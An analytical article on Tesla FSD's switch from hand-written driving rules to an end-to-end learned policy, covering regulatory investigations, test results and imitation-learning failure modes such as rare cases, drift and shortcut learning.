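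In a third account, the owner's car signalled left on streets with a shared turning lane in the middle, moved into that lane and stayed in it for block after block, even when the next turn was to the right. The screen showed the turn arrows and the yellow lines, so the information had apparently reached some part of the software. The owner said the problem had lasted nearly a year but did not give a version number, so the account is not evidence for or against either kind of planner.

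For versions 13 and 14, the complaints to NHTSA are the most promising source. The agency published their reference numbers, so anyone can look up what the drivers wrote. But its summary does not sort the complaints by version, and drivers may not mention which version they had. The crash reports may be less useful. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (November 2026), Hill and Parkinson questioned how much the public can learn from federal crash records with so much of the text blacked out.

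None of these reports gives a rate, and complaint counts from different years are hard to compare because FSD's use has grown. Owners may also stop reporting a fault they have come to expect.

### The missing comparison

FSD has made lane errors, including going straight from turn-only lanes, both before version 12 and during the period NHTSA is now investigating. Nobody has shown publicly that the old code did better at the junctions where the new software fails.

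Neither the release note for version 12 nor Musk's examples of deleted code covers turn-only lanes. A Tesla engineer could settle part of the question by saying which rules version 11 had for turn-only lanes and whether version 12 kept any of them.

NHTSA has asked for something close to this. Tesla must describe every software change related to the violations, with the reason for it and the versions before and after, give its own view of the causes, and hand over its tests. But in a memo of 4 March 2026, the agency extended the deadline for the tests and software changes to 13 April and recorded an agreement that those answers would cover only FSD (Supervised). Tesla adopted that name in spring 2024, when version 12 was already reaching customers. If the agreement covers only software released under that name, Tesla did not have to hand over its tests of version 11, and it may not have had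 to explain the switch to version 12.

The agency also asked for the miles that cars drove with FSD engaged in each month up to November 2025. Together with the date and version of each incident, these figures would give a rate of known lane errors per mile before and after the switch. The comparison would be rough, because people may have used the newer version on harder roads and Tesla may have become better at recording errors. NHTSA did ask Tesla to separate buyers, subscribers and people on free trials, which would help show whether the mix of users had changed.

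Even a reliable rate would not identify particular regressions. To find those, Tesla would need to compare both versions at the same places. It could start with the coordinates of each known failure and look for earlier drives by version 11 cars through the same junction, in the same lane and on the same route. It would have to check that the markings and the map had not changed between drives, and count successes as well as failures.

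Where no such drives exist, Tesla could reconstruct the junction in a simulator and run both versions through it many times. If the newer version went straight on and version 11 did not, engineers could switch off version 11's rule for turn-only lanes and run it again. If version 11 then began to make the same mistake, that would link the regression to the deleted code.

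## What hand-written special cases contain that driving data may lack

A hand-written special case, such as a rule about turn-only lanes, records that the system once failed in a particular situation. It can also contain knowledge that recordings of traffic don't, such as a point of law, and it applies every time the software detects its condition, even if that happens once a year. Training data can supply much of what is lost when the rule is deleted, but usually only if somebody deliberately puts it there.

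### What a deletion removes

The rules for the junction described earlier might look like this in code, including the one for worn arrows (the code is invented and much simplified):

```
# Added after cars went straight on where the painted arrow had worn away
arrow = camera.arrow(my_lane)
if arrow is unreadable:
    arrow = map.arrow(my_lane)

if arrow == LEFT_ONLY and route == STRAIGHT:
    if right_lane.has_gap and line_is_not_solid:
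        move_right()
    else:
        turn_left()
        find_new_route()
```

The comment at the top records a failure. Ideally, the developer would also have a specification, a document listing everything the software has to do, with an entry about worn arrows. But if an engineer fixes the code after a bad test drive and nobody updates the document, the requirement exists only in the code. After years of such fixes, the special cases amount to a specification that was never written up as a document. The old code probably survives in the company's archive, but someone has to read it and pick out the special cases from a great deal of ordinary calculation.

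The test for `LEFT_ONLY` reflects the law that drivers must follow the arrow even when the road ahead is clear. The last two lines also put obeying the law ahead of keeping to the route, so the car takes a detour. Some human drivers in the wrong lane instead push into the next lane at the last moment or go straight on. A network trained on clips of human driving learns from these bad examples too, unless someone removes them.

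A hand-written rule works the same way whether the situation it covers arises at one junction in ten or one in ten thousand. An engineer could write the rule after a single failure, whereas a network generally needs many examples before its behaviour changes reliably.

Now suppose the engineers had also kept the failure as a test:

```
test worn_arrow:
    scene: left-turn lane, paint unreadable, map arrow LEFT_ONLY
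    route: STRAIGHT
    run 1,000 times with different traffic, light and speed
    pass if the car never goes straight on from this lane
```

A test written for a special case remains usable after the hand-written rule is deleted. It records the situation and the standard for passing, and it applies to any planner because it doesn't depend on how the car reaches its decision. However, it doesn't supply the right response. If the new network wrongly goes straight on in 40 of 1,000 test runs, the engineers know about the problem but still have to fix it by changing the training or putting a rule back.

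The old tests may also be in the wrong form. A test for a separate planner can be a short list of lanes and arrows, but an end-to-end model needs camera images. To reuse such a test, the team needs video of the original failure or a way to recreate the scene realistically.

### Stop signs

The law requires drivers to stop completely at stop signs, but hardly any do. Kothari reports that, according to Elluswamy, Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people actually stop. In the August 2023 demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at one stop sign and rolled over the painted line without stopping. Musk had said that the new version contained no line of code to make it stop at stop signs.

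Imitation learning reproduces this habit because it is common. Suppose the network has only two options, a full stop and a rolling stop, and gives the full stop a probability p. If a share q of the drivers in the clips stop fully, a standard loss for such choices averages

L(p) = −q · log p − (1 − q) · log(1 − p)

and is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.005, a perfectly trained network gives the full stop a probability of 0.5%. A car that always takes the likelier option would never stop fully, and one that picks at random according to the probabilities would do so at one sign in 200.

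Collecting more clips of the same kind doesn't help, because the share of full stops stays the same. A million approaches to stop signs would include about 5,000 full stops, which is enough to learn from, but the network would also see 995,000 approaches in which the driver rolled through.

Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz run Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems that competes with Tesla's approach. In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, they argue more generally that an end-to-end model trained by imitation learns the path a human would probably take, given the preceding video, and is therefore more likely to produce "common & incorrect" behaviour than "rare & correct" behaviour. Their examples of the former are rolling stops, cutting into queues and reckless driving. They note that developers of language models address the same problem by adding a reward that separates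 correct answers from incorrect ones.

The usual reply is that developers don't have to train on whatever drivers happen to do. In the example above, the training program could count each full stop k times, which changes the best value of p to

p = kq / (kq + 1 − q)

Counting each full stop 199 times in training raises the probability of a full stop to 50%, and counting it 19,701 times raises it to 99%. Throwing out the clips of rolling stops would be simpler. Tesla evidently did something of this kind, since Musk said the company had artificially trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it. He also said that large amounts of mediocre data don't improve driving. In Europe, Tesla's trained operators drive by hand to record good examples for the network, and they have covered about two million miles under this programme, called Golden Manual.

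Filtering answers the claim that imitation must copy bad habits, but somebody has to know what correct driving is before they can select it. The filter for stop signs might be "keep the clip only if the car's speed reached zero before the line", which is a hand-written rule that runs on the training computers instead of in the car. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz make this objection when they describe the deleted code as "shifted to offline". Stop signs suit filtering because everyone knows the law and a program can easily check the speed. If a special case was the only record of some odd requirement, nobody will think to write a filter for it.

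Filtering the clips also doesn't guarantee that the network will learn to make a full stop whenever one is required. If most of the full stops in the remaining clips happened because another car was crossing, the network may learn to stop for the car and still roll through when the junction is empty.

Tesla's own tests suggest that the training has worked at most stop signs but not all. For its European application, the company drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Munich, Barcelona, Rome, Paris and Copenhagen between June and November 2025. It counted a failure whenever the safety driver had to step in to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation. These are some of the 24 types of situation in Tesla's results:

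| Situation | Tests | Failures | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way to trams | 1,181 | 0 | 100% |
| Crosswalks | 47,474 | 161 | 99.66% |
| School zones | 652 | 3 | 99.54% |
| Traffic lights | 34,024 | 846 | 97.51% |
| Highway exits | 861 | 51 | 94.08% |
| Stop signs | 2,707 | 191 | 92.94% |
| Staying out of bus lanes | 1,329 | 95 | 92.85% |

Stop signs and bus lanes had the lowest pass rates. In both, the car often has to obey the law when nothing else in the scene calls for it, such as when the junction is empty or the bus lane is the quickest way forward. A tram or a pedestrian, by contrast, is a visible reason to stop. This fits Mobileye's argument quite well, but the evidence is thin. Tesla made 611 runs over the same six routes, so the 2,707 tests come from a small number of signs, and one awkward junction could account for many of the failures. Tesla doesn't say how many were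 rolling stops, and it classes no failure in any category as safety-critical. Pass rates for highway exits were almost as low, but the difficulty there is more likely to be getting into the right lane in time.

### When the rule itself breaks the law

Hand-written code does not necessarily obey stop signs either. In October 2020, Tesla gave its early FSD testers a function called "rolling stop", which let the car pass through some junctions at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) contains Tesla's description of it. The car would roll through only if seven conditions held:

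- The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
- Every road into the junction had a stop sign.
- The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car would stop completely. This careful special case encodes a traffic violation. Somebody at Tesla decided that the car should do what most drivers do, and coded that behavior three years before a network learned the same habit from video.

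Tesla's function for rolling through stop signs was written in code, so the regulator, NHTSA, could discuss the exact conditions that limited it with the company. They met on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 cars involved. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function, and it planned to start in early February to send out a software version that disabled it. When a learned policy rolls through stop signs, there is no list of conditions to read and no single function to switch off.

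Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) regard this sort of control as essential. In *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, they argue that developers should be able to fix a repeatable mistake immediately without making the rest of the system worse, and they call end-to-end models "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. The rolling-stop recall is an example of the quick repair they want. But disabling one function did not make the old software reliable at junctions. Fortune (2023) reported that the February 2023 recall of 362,758 cars over turn-only lanes also covered incomplete stops.

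### School zones

Many speed limits near schools apply only at certain hours on school days. To obey one, the car needs to detect the sign and have access to the time and the school's calendar. The calendar isn't visible in the video, but there may be hints that the school is open, such as children on the pavement or a queue of parents' cars. A network could learn from those hints, but they are absent on a quiet morning when the limit still applies. Elluswamy's 2026 list of the network's inputs doesn't mention a clock or a calendar, although the map data might include the limit's hours.

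*We took a self-driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) gives the most direct evidence of trouble. Zheng and his colleagues at the University of Queensland used a Model Y with FSD every day for more than 100 days and recorded over 500 safety-critical events. At speed limits that depend on the time of day, such as those in school zones, they had to intervene in more than 90% of cases. Once, the car obeyed a school limit in the evening, long after the school had closed, apparently because it responded to the sign without taking account of the hours.

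On 9 October 2026 NHTSA opened defect petition DP26010, which alleges that Tesla's Robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. It covers about 1,000 Model Ys and Cybercabs from model year 2026. A defect petition is a request from a member of the public, and NHTSA still has to decide whether to investigate. The evidence so far consists of the petitioner's complaint and three social media videos, and includes no crashes.

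Tesla's pass rate of 99.54% in European school zones may conflict less with Zheng's experience than it appears to. The 652 tests again come from repeated runs past the same few places, and Tesla doesn't say how many of the limits depended on the time or whether they were in force when the car passed. Signs also differ between countries. The Queensland result is probably the better guide to time-dependent limits because it concerns them specifically, but it comes from one car in one state.

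A developer can get the missing knowledge from outside the recordings. According to Streetsblog (2025), the city of Austin gave Tesla maps of its schools and school zones before the Robotaxi service began there. A hand-written rule can use such a map immediately by lowering the car's maximum speed inside a marked zone during the marked hours. A network that receives the same map as an input also needs training clips in which drivers slow down in marked zones, so that it can learn to connect the two. If the drivers in those clips tend to speed past schools, the network can learn to do the same, as with rolling stops.

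No public evidence shows that version 11 had a rule for school zones or handled them any better, so none of this can be called a regression yet.

### The Belgian speed tests

In November 2026 articles from several outlets, including *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) and *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026), reported that FSD broke speed limits and overtook cyclists illegally in European tests. Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, ran the tests over three days in July, covering about 400 km. Claims Journal had already reported the results in September, in *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

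FSD exceeded the limit in 55% of the 30 km/h zones, driving at 44 km/h on average. In 90% of the zones, the screen showed the wrong limit, typically 50 km/h, even though it had just shown that the system recognised the 30 sign. Belgium also has cycle streets, where cars may not overtake cyclists and the limit is 30. FSD never displayed the correct limit in the six that the group tested. It also repeatedly tried to overtake, and the driver had to stop it several times.

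The car could evidently read the signs, but it failed to work out how long a limit lasts or what limit a type of street implies. The traffic code specifies both. A 30 zone continues past junctions until a sign ends it. Software that treated the zone sign as an ordinary limit, which lapses at the next junction, would go back to 50 as this car did, though the tests don't establish that this was the cause. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* gives 30 as the general rule in the capital, with 50 or 70 only on certain major roads, so even an unsigned street there is likely to have a limit of 30. An engineer can write that default in one line, whereas a network has to infer it from how people drive in Brussels, and some of them speed. Belgium is not among the eight countries that Tesla lists as having the most test and training mileage.

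The learned policy isn't to blame for all of this. The number on the screen may come from a map or from hand-written code, in which case the error is an example of a bad rule. Some of the speeding is also deliberate. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected limit in certain cases, to match the surrounding traffic and to correct for limits the system has got wrong. To support its request, Tesla analysed 680 moments when the car was above the limit it had determined, and in 98% of them the car was no faster than the median of the vehicles around it. That is a reasonable defence against the charge of reckless driving, but it makes other drivers the standard, which Mobileye warns about.

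Regulators disagree about whether that is acceptable. *La Suède demande à l'UE de rejeter le système FSD de Tesla* (newmobility.news, 2026) reports that Sweden's Transport Administration wants the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla disables the feature. Countries that have approved the system answer that the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. The member states may vote on 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), a briefing on FSD, which Tesla now calls "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe.

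The Belgian results show a network-based system missing local legal knowledge that a hand-written rule could include. They can't show a regression either. The Dutch regulator gave the first European approval only in April 2026, so customers in Belgium never had version 11 to compare with.

### The case against special cases

A rule that applies whenever the software detects its condition also applies when the detection is false, and false detections can outnumber real ones when the condition is rare. Suppose one junction in 10,000 has an unusual marking. The camera system recognises it 99% of the time and wrongly reports it at 0.1% of other junctions. Over 10,000 junctions, the rule will apply correctly about once and wrongly about ten times. If the rule makes the car brake or turn off its route, it may do more harm than the failure it was meant to prevent. These rates are invented, but the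 problem arises whenever false alarms outnumber real cases. A learned policy can weigh a doubtful marking against the other clues in view.

Special cases can also conflict. One rule may forbid crossing a solid line, another may require 1.5 metres of space when passing a cyclist, and a third may forbid holding up traffic. On a narrow road behind a slow cyclist, the car can't satisfy all three, so an engineer has to decide which takes priority. With 1,000 rules, there are 499,500 pairs that could conflict. Most never will, but someone has to find those that do, and each new rule adds to the work. Hand-written code can therefore get worse too, when a rule added for one junction overrides an older rule elsewhere.

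No list of rules can cover every situation. Zheng had hardly noticed a small bridge in his neighbourhood until FSD began weaving from side to side almost every time it approached. An engineer could add a rule for that bridge, but not for every bridge with odd markings. The Belgian testers also found that FSD was cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists and often gave way before it had to. Such behaviour is difficult to write down as a set of conditions, and FSD seems to have learned it by imitation.

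Despite their objections, Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) say in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* that end-to-end learning can still work, though simply collecting more data brings diminishing returns. Their *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), published the same day, describes a tool called Meteor that separates finding a model's failures from fixing them.

The argument that situations on the road are unlimited is weaker for duties set by law. Zheng says most of the events his team recorded were everyday situations, including school speed limits, roundabouts, railway crossings and merges. Engineers can list the signs and markings in a country's traffic code, and for many of them the correct response is fixed. A hand-written rule helps much less at a merge where two lanes take turns, because the right moment to go depends on what the other driver does.

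## How gaps in training data become driving errors

If a developer deletes the rule for turn-only lanes and puts no filter or penalty in its place, the network can learn the behaviour only from its training clips. This can go wrong in three ways. The clips may show the situation too rarely (rarity). The car may stray into positions that no clip shows (drift). Or the clips may show the situation often enough, but the network may learn a cue that merely accompanies the right action (a shortcut).

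### Rarity

At some junctions, the left lane has a left-turn arrow even though the road visibly continues straight ahead of that lane on the far side. If this pattern appeared in 1 of every 200,000 clips, and each clip showed one junction, a training set of 10 million clips would contain it 50 times. These numbers are invented.

The imitation loss is an average over all the clips, so it can be split into a common part and a rare part:

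L = (1 − p) · L_common + p · L_rare

Here p is 1/200,000, L_rare is the average squared steering error on the 50 clips, and L_common is the average on the rest. If the network's steering is typically 2 degrees off, L_common is 4. If it goes straight in the 50 clips, where the drivers steered 20 degrees left, L_rare is 400 and the total loss is about 4.002. Learning to handle the turn-only lane as well as everything else would lower the loss only to 4.000, and improving the steering in all the other clips from 2 degrees off to 1.9995 would lower it by about as much.

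On the road, a fleet that passes through 10 million junctions a day encounters the same pattern 50 times a day.

A large network can often fit 50 unusual clips as well as the ordinary ones, even though they contribute a tiny share of the loss, but what it learns from them may not carry over to other junctions. If all 50 come from three junctions in one city, the network may have learned to turn left when it sees a particular petrol station. Most of the 50 drivers were also probably turning left anyway. If one in ten had a route that continued straight, only five clips show the conflict that the deleted rule resolved.

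A corner case can also be a rare combination of ordinary conditions, each of which any engineer would have thought of separately. If 1 arrow in 100 is badly worn, the sun shines into the camera at 1 junction in 50, and the car is in the wrong lane for its route at 1 in 40, all three coincide at 1 junction in 200,000, provided they are independent.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports that in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a driving network reacted better to other cars the more common their model and colour were in its training data. A car's colour has no bearing on whether to brake for it, so a programmer would never have written a braking rule that depended on colour.

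A developer who knows about a rare pattern can count its clips more often, as with the full stops at stop signs. Counting each of the 50 clips 1,000 times raises their share of the loss to about 0.5%. (Changing the mix of clips in this way can also spoil behaviour elsewhere.)

### How much the clips have missed

There is a simple way to estimate how often a car will meet something that its training data don't contain at all. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it from their wartime codebreaking. Sort the n clips into types, count the types that appear exactly once, and call that number n₁. The estimated probability that the next clip belongs to a type not yet seen is

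M = n₁ / n

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains the formula as a test that treats each clip in turn as the new one. The test removes the clip from the collection and checks whether its type occurs among the others. The type is missing exactly when it appeared only once in the full collection. The share of such clips therefore estimates how often a new clip will be of a type not already in the collection.

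Suppose a developer sorts a million junction clips by lane layout, markings and signs, and finds 2,000 types that appear only once. Dividing 2,000 by a million gives the Good-Turing estimate of the share of junctions whose type is missing from the clips, which is 0.2%, or one junction in 500. A fleet that passes 10 million junctions a day would then meet about 20,000 of an unseen type. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of clips. For a million clips, the typical error is therefore at most about 0.08 percentage points, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful.

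The formula assumes that the clips are independent random draws from the driving the car will do. Tesla's training clips don't meet this assumption because the company selects a small, varied part of what its cars record. Tesla would have to make the estimate from a random sample taken before that selection, then check which of the types its training set covers.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a type of scenario. If the developer distinguishes wet roads from dry ones, many types split in two and more of them appear only once. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that one can always find a new type of scenario in the real world. The estimate is most useful for comparing two collections under the same definitions.

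A type with 50 clips doesn't count as unseen, even if 50 are far too few to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to such cases by estimating the probability of meeting any situation that appears in the data fewer than a chosen number of times. With a threshold of 1,000 clips, the turn-only pattern above would count as a blind spot.

### Drift

Suppose the car should keep right at the junction where the road divides, but the network steers slightly too far left. Half a second later, the car is straddling the line between the two lanes. Drivers in the clips were hardly ever in that position, so training has done little to determine what the network does next. If it steers further left, the car ends up in the turning lane and can't legally go back once the solid line begins.

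In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how bad these errors can get. In outline, suppose the policy makes T decisions, each with a penalty of 0 if it is right and at most 1 if it is wrong. Suppose also that the human driver makes no mistakes, and that the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step as long as the car is somewhere a human driver would have been.

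Until its first mistake, the car is in familiar positions, so the probability that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε. After that there is no guarantee, and in the worst case every remaining decision is wrong. A first mistake at step 1 costs up to T, one at step 2 up to T − 1, and so on:

extra cost ≤ ε · [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε · T(T + 1)/2

Ross and Bagnell's own bound is εT², which also covers mistakes concentrated at the start of the drive. Either way, the extra error can grow with the square of the number of steps.

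A car that makes ten decisions a second goes through 600 steps in a minute. If ε is 1 in 100,000 and each mistake stays isolated, the car makes an average of 0.006 wrong decisions a minute. In the worst case, it averages 1.8, or 300 times as many. Over two minutes, the worst-case average rises to 7.2.

Waymo researchers ran into this problem with a network trained on about 30 million examples, or 60 days of continuous driving (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, *ChauffeurNet*, 2018). They gave it a clean overhead drawing of the scene, with the lanes, traffic lights, stop signs and other vehicles already marked, so its mistakes had little to do with perception. It still got stuck behind parked cars or hit them. In one simulated test, the researchers placed the car off-centre in its lane and at an angle as it approached a curve. The network trained by imitation alone recovered in none of 20 variations.

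The researchers then created the missing examples from recorded drives by shifting the car by up to half a metre, turning it by up to 60 degrees, and drawing a smooth path back to where the driver had ended up. Trained with these examples, the network recovered in half of the 20 variations. It recovered in all 20 after the researchers also added penalties for collisions and leaving the road, and reduced the weight of imitation in the loss. This final network drove far better than the first one, although it matched the human driver less closely on recorded drives.

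### When drift stays small

The squared growth is a worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that some problems reach it, but they also give conditions under which the extra cost grows only in proportion to T:

extra cost ≤ u · T · ε

Here ε is the policy's error rate in the positions it reaches itself, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a driver can correct any mistake within a few steps, u is small and doesn't grow with the length of the drive.

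This is often true in the middle of a lane, where a human driver can correct a 20-centimetre error in a second or two, but less so at a turn-only lane. There, the car can correct a mistake with a little steering before the solid line begins. Ten metres later, it has to take a detour or make an illegal manoeuvre.

The bound also requires a low error rate in the positions the policy itself reaches. To achieve this, Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, a training procedure in which the policy drives and an expert supplies the right action for each position it reaches. The developer adds these examples to the training data and repeats the process. Drivers who take over from a supervised system can provide similar examples, because their corrections start where the network went wrong.

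Foster, Block and Misra (2024) found in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation with a logarithmic loss can avoid the squared growth. If the total penalty for a drive has a fixed upper limit, the loss of performance need not grow with the drive's length, and it didn't in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. But the proof assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. If the total penalty can grow with the length of the drive, the result also depends on how consistent the expert is. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the loss of performance grows at most in proportion to the length. Human drivers vary, and Foster and colleagues show that for experts who vary, squared growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable.

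Steering is also hard to imitate because an angle can take any value, so a network almost never matches the driver's exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed control problems for policies that always give the same output for the same input and change it smoothly as the input changes. In these problems, a policy's error while running, relative to its error on the recordings, grows exponentially with the number of steps. If an error doubled every second, 2 centimetres would become more than a metre in six seconds.

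This happens even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. In one simulation, applying no control at all eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert. In systems where disturbances don't die out, no method that learns only from an expert's recordings can avoid the problem in general. Driving is one of these systems, because a car doesn't return to its lane without steering.

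These constructions are deliberately difficult, and there are ways around them. A policy can commit to several actions at once before observing again, or choose among several possible movements instead of averaging them. Both helped in the simulations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops the first further. Plain imitation also works if the expert's recordings vary widely enough around the usual path. The Waymo researchers achieved roughly this with their shifted cars.

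### Shortcuts

Suppose 1,000 training clips show a driver behind another car in a lane marked with a left-turn arrow. The driver turns left in all of them. The car in front also turns left in 995, but illegally goes straight on in the other five. A network that follows the arrow matches the driver every time, and one that follows the car in front matches the driver 99.5% of the time. Only five clips distinguish the two strategies, and cars are much easier to detect than painted arrows. If the network learns to follow the car in front, it will go straight on from the turning lane whenever that car does.

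A model is even more likely to rely on the previous action. A driver who makes ten decisions a second makes 400 during a 40-second approach to a junction. If the driver goes straight except for one lane change, the rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only twice, when the lane change begins and when it ends. The rule is over 99% accurate, but a car that followed it would never change lanes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this "copycat problem" as widespread in networks that receive a record of the recent past.

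de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, explain why such networks pass ordinary tests. Imagine training a network on video that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on. It will predict the recordings very well, because the light is always on while the driver is braking. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, and the car doesn't brake until the light comes on.

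An earlier experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* shows the same pattern. One network received the car's past positions and an otherwise identical one did not. The network with the extra information predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 0.83 against 0.99. When it drove, however, it needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The results varied a good deal between runs, but this network did worse on every driving measure.

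Bansal and colleagues warn that a network given the car's past motion may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down. When the network drives by itself, nothing starts the slowing, so the car never stops. To prevent this in Waymo's network, they hid the past motion in half of the training examples. The final network passed 20 tests with stop signs and 20 with the signs removed, so it was responding to the signs.

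Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault, the inertia problem. A stopped car is nearly always still stopped a moment later, so a network given the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped. Some of their simulated cars stopped at a light and never started again. This failure became more common as the researchers increased the training data from 2 to 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. In most of the tests, 10 hours gave the best driving overall.

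One remedy for the inertia problem was to make the network also estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it had to use visual cues such as the light and the free road ahead. In an unfamiliar town with new weather, this raised the share of successful trips from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. The problem became less common but did not disappear.

A driving model can also use the route as a shortcut. Many research systems receive the route as a series of points in the middle of the correct lane, about 30 metres apart. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) compared these points with plain commands such as "turn right". The car completed 84% of its route on average with points and 56% with commands. The points helped because the network had learned to steer straight at the nearest one, which hid the car's drift by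 bringing it back to the centre of its lane.

When the next point on the route lay round a corner, the car cut across the turn into the oncoming lane. A car that heads straight for the next point would also drive straight on from a turn-only lane, despite the arrow, if that point were straight across the junction. Jaeger and colleagues reduced the problem by changing how the network passes information about the road layout to the part that plans the path, and by adding training examples with shifted and rotated views. Together, the two changes cut collisions with fixed objects from 1.04 to 0.10 per kilometre.

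### What larger networks and datasets have changed

Most of these experiments used small networks and little data by today's standards. Codevilla's 100 hours came from one simulated town, while Tesla says it chooses from 500 years of driving. We therefore can't use the experiments' numbers to estimate how often a current car fails. The important question is which of the problems shrink with larger networks and more data.

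The problem of rare cases should shrink slowly as training sets and networks grow. Ten times as many clips would contain the turn-only pattern 500 times instead of 50, and a larger network can fit those clips without doing worse on the common ones. But the pattern's share of the loss would still be 1 in 200,000. As Mobileye's executives argue, each further improvement in rare cases takes more data than the last.

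*Centaur* (Sima, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner that scores 92.6% on a standard test with recorded scenes, close to the 94.8% of human drivers. The paper also reports a substantial gap between planners and human drivers on 229 difficult moments selected from the test's 12,146, including roundabouts, bad weather and uncommon traffic signs. Part of that gap comes from the selection, which started by ranking the scenes by how well a leading planner had done. Even so, a planner can come within about two points of human drivers on average and remain well behind them in a particular 2% of cases.

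Developers have made the most progress with drift. They can now create artificial recovery examples, have the system plan several actions together, and train it in simulators where its mistakes affect what happens next. Guan and colleagues see recovery from a policy's own errors as one of the main uses of reinforcement learning in driving. Adding more recordings without changing the method helps less. In the constructions by Simchowitz and colleagues, more recordings reduce the initial error, but the remaining error still grows at the same rate.

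More data can correct a shortcut only if it includes cases where the shortcut fails. Following the car in front is wrong in five of the 1,000 clips, so a larger network with more clips has some evidence of when not to follow. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robotics shortcut with no such counterexamples. Part of a network can match its training target exactly by copying one of its inputs, and "no amount of data removes" the shortcut. The paper calls causal confusion a standing hazard of imitation learning, and says that researchers have needed a separate fix for each form and haven't shown that any fix works on another.

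The same paper mentions a general remedy called DAgger, which asks the expert for the right action while the policy is running, but describes it as expensive. Tesla has an advantage because over a million customers supervise its software. If the car follows another vehicle into a turn-only lane and the customer steers out, the recording is a counterexample that ordinary driving seldom supplies. It helps only if Tesla's triggers select it and the customer steers soon enough to show what the car should have done.

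### Situations nobody programmed

Supporters of learned driving reply that a network can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for and that may never have appeared in its data.

Codevilla's network learned its manoeuvres from training data collected in one town, rather than having them programmed. It completed 97% of its trips in familiar conditions and 90% on the empty roads of another town in unfamiliar weather. In dense traffic in the new town, however, its success rate was 24%. It also had no chance to learn to change lanes, a skill needed for turn-only lanes, because the program that produced its training data never did so.

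In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) put the claim to a harder test. They took recorded scenes and added things that recordings seldom contain, such as construction sites, pedestrians stepping out at bus stops, and crashed cars blocking the lane. They also changed some routes so that the car had to move over by up to three lanes. The learned planners had trained only on ordinary recordings.

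One learned planner, DTPP, changed lanes to get past an accident. It scored only 18 out of 100 in the accident scenes, but the other seven planners, including all the hand-written ones, scored zero. Across all the scenes, DTPP scored 25, compared with 73 on common driving. The best hand-written planner also fell, from 92 to 42. The five learned planners scored between 17 and 40 on reaching the lane that the route required, which a car needs to do when it is in a turn-only lane by mistake.

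The planners in that test were small networks trained only on driving. A model also trained on text and images from the internet may have learned what an arrow with the word ONLY means before it is trained on any driving clips. Hallgarten and colleagues found some support for this when they had a language model choose the manoeuvre and a hand-written planner carry it out. This combination got the best score on their test. Waymo's use of a module trained with Gemini rests on a similar idea.

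Learning what a marking means doesn't help a driving model if it has no effect on the steering. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, models that control robots from images and written instructions are often largely insensitive to changes in the wording, and one explanation is that the dense stream of images overrides the short instruction. A painted marking that takes up a small part of a large video input could be overridden in the same way, though the robot experiments don't test that.

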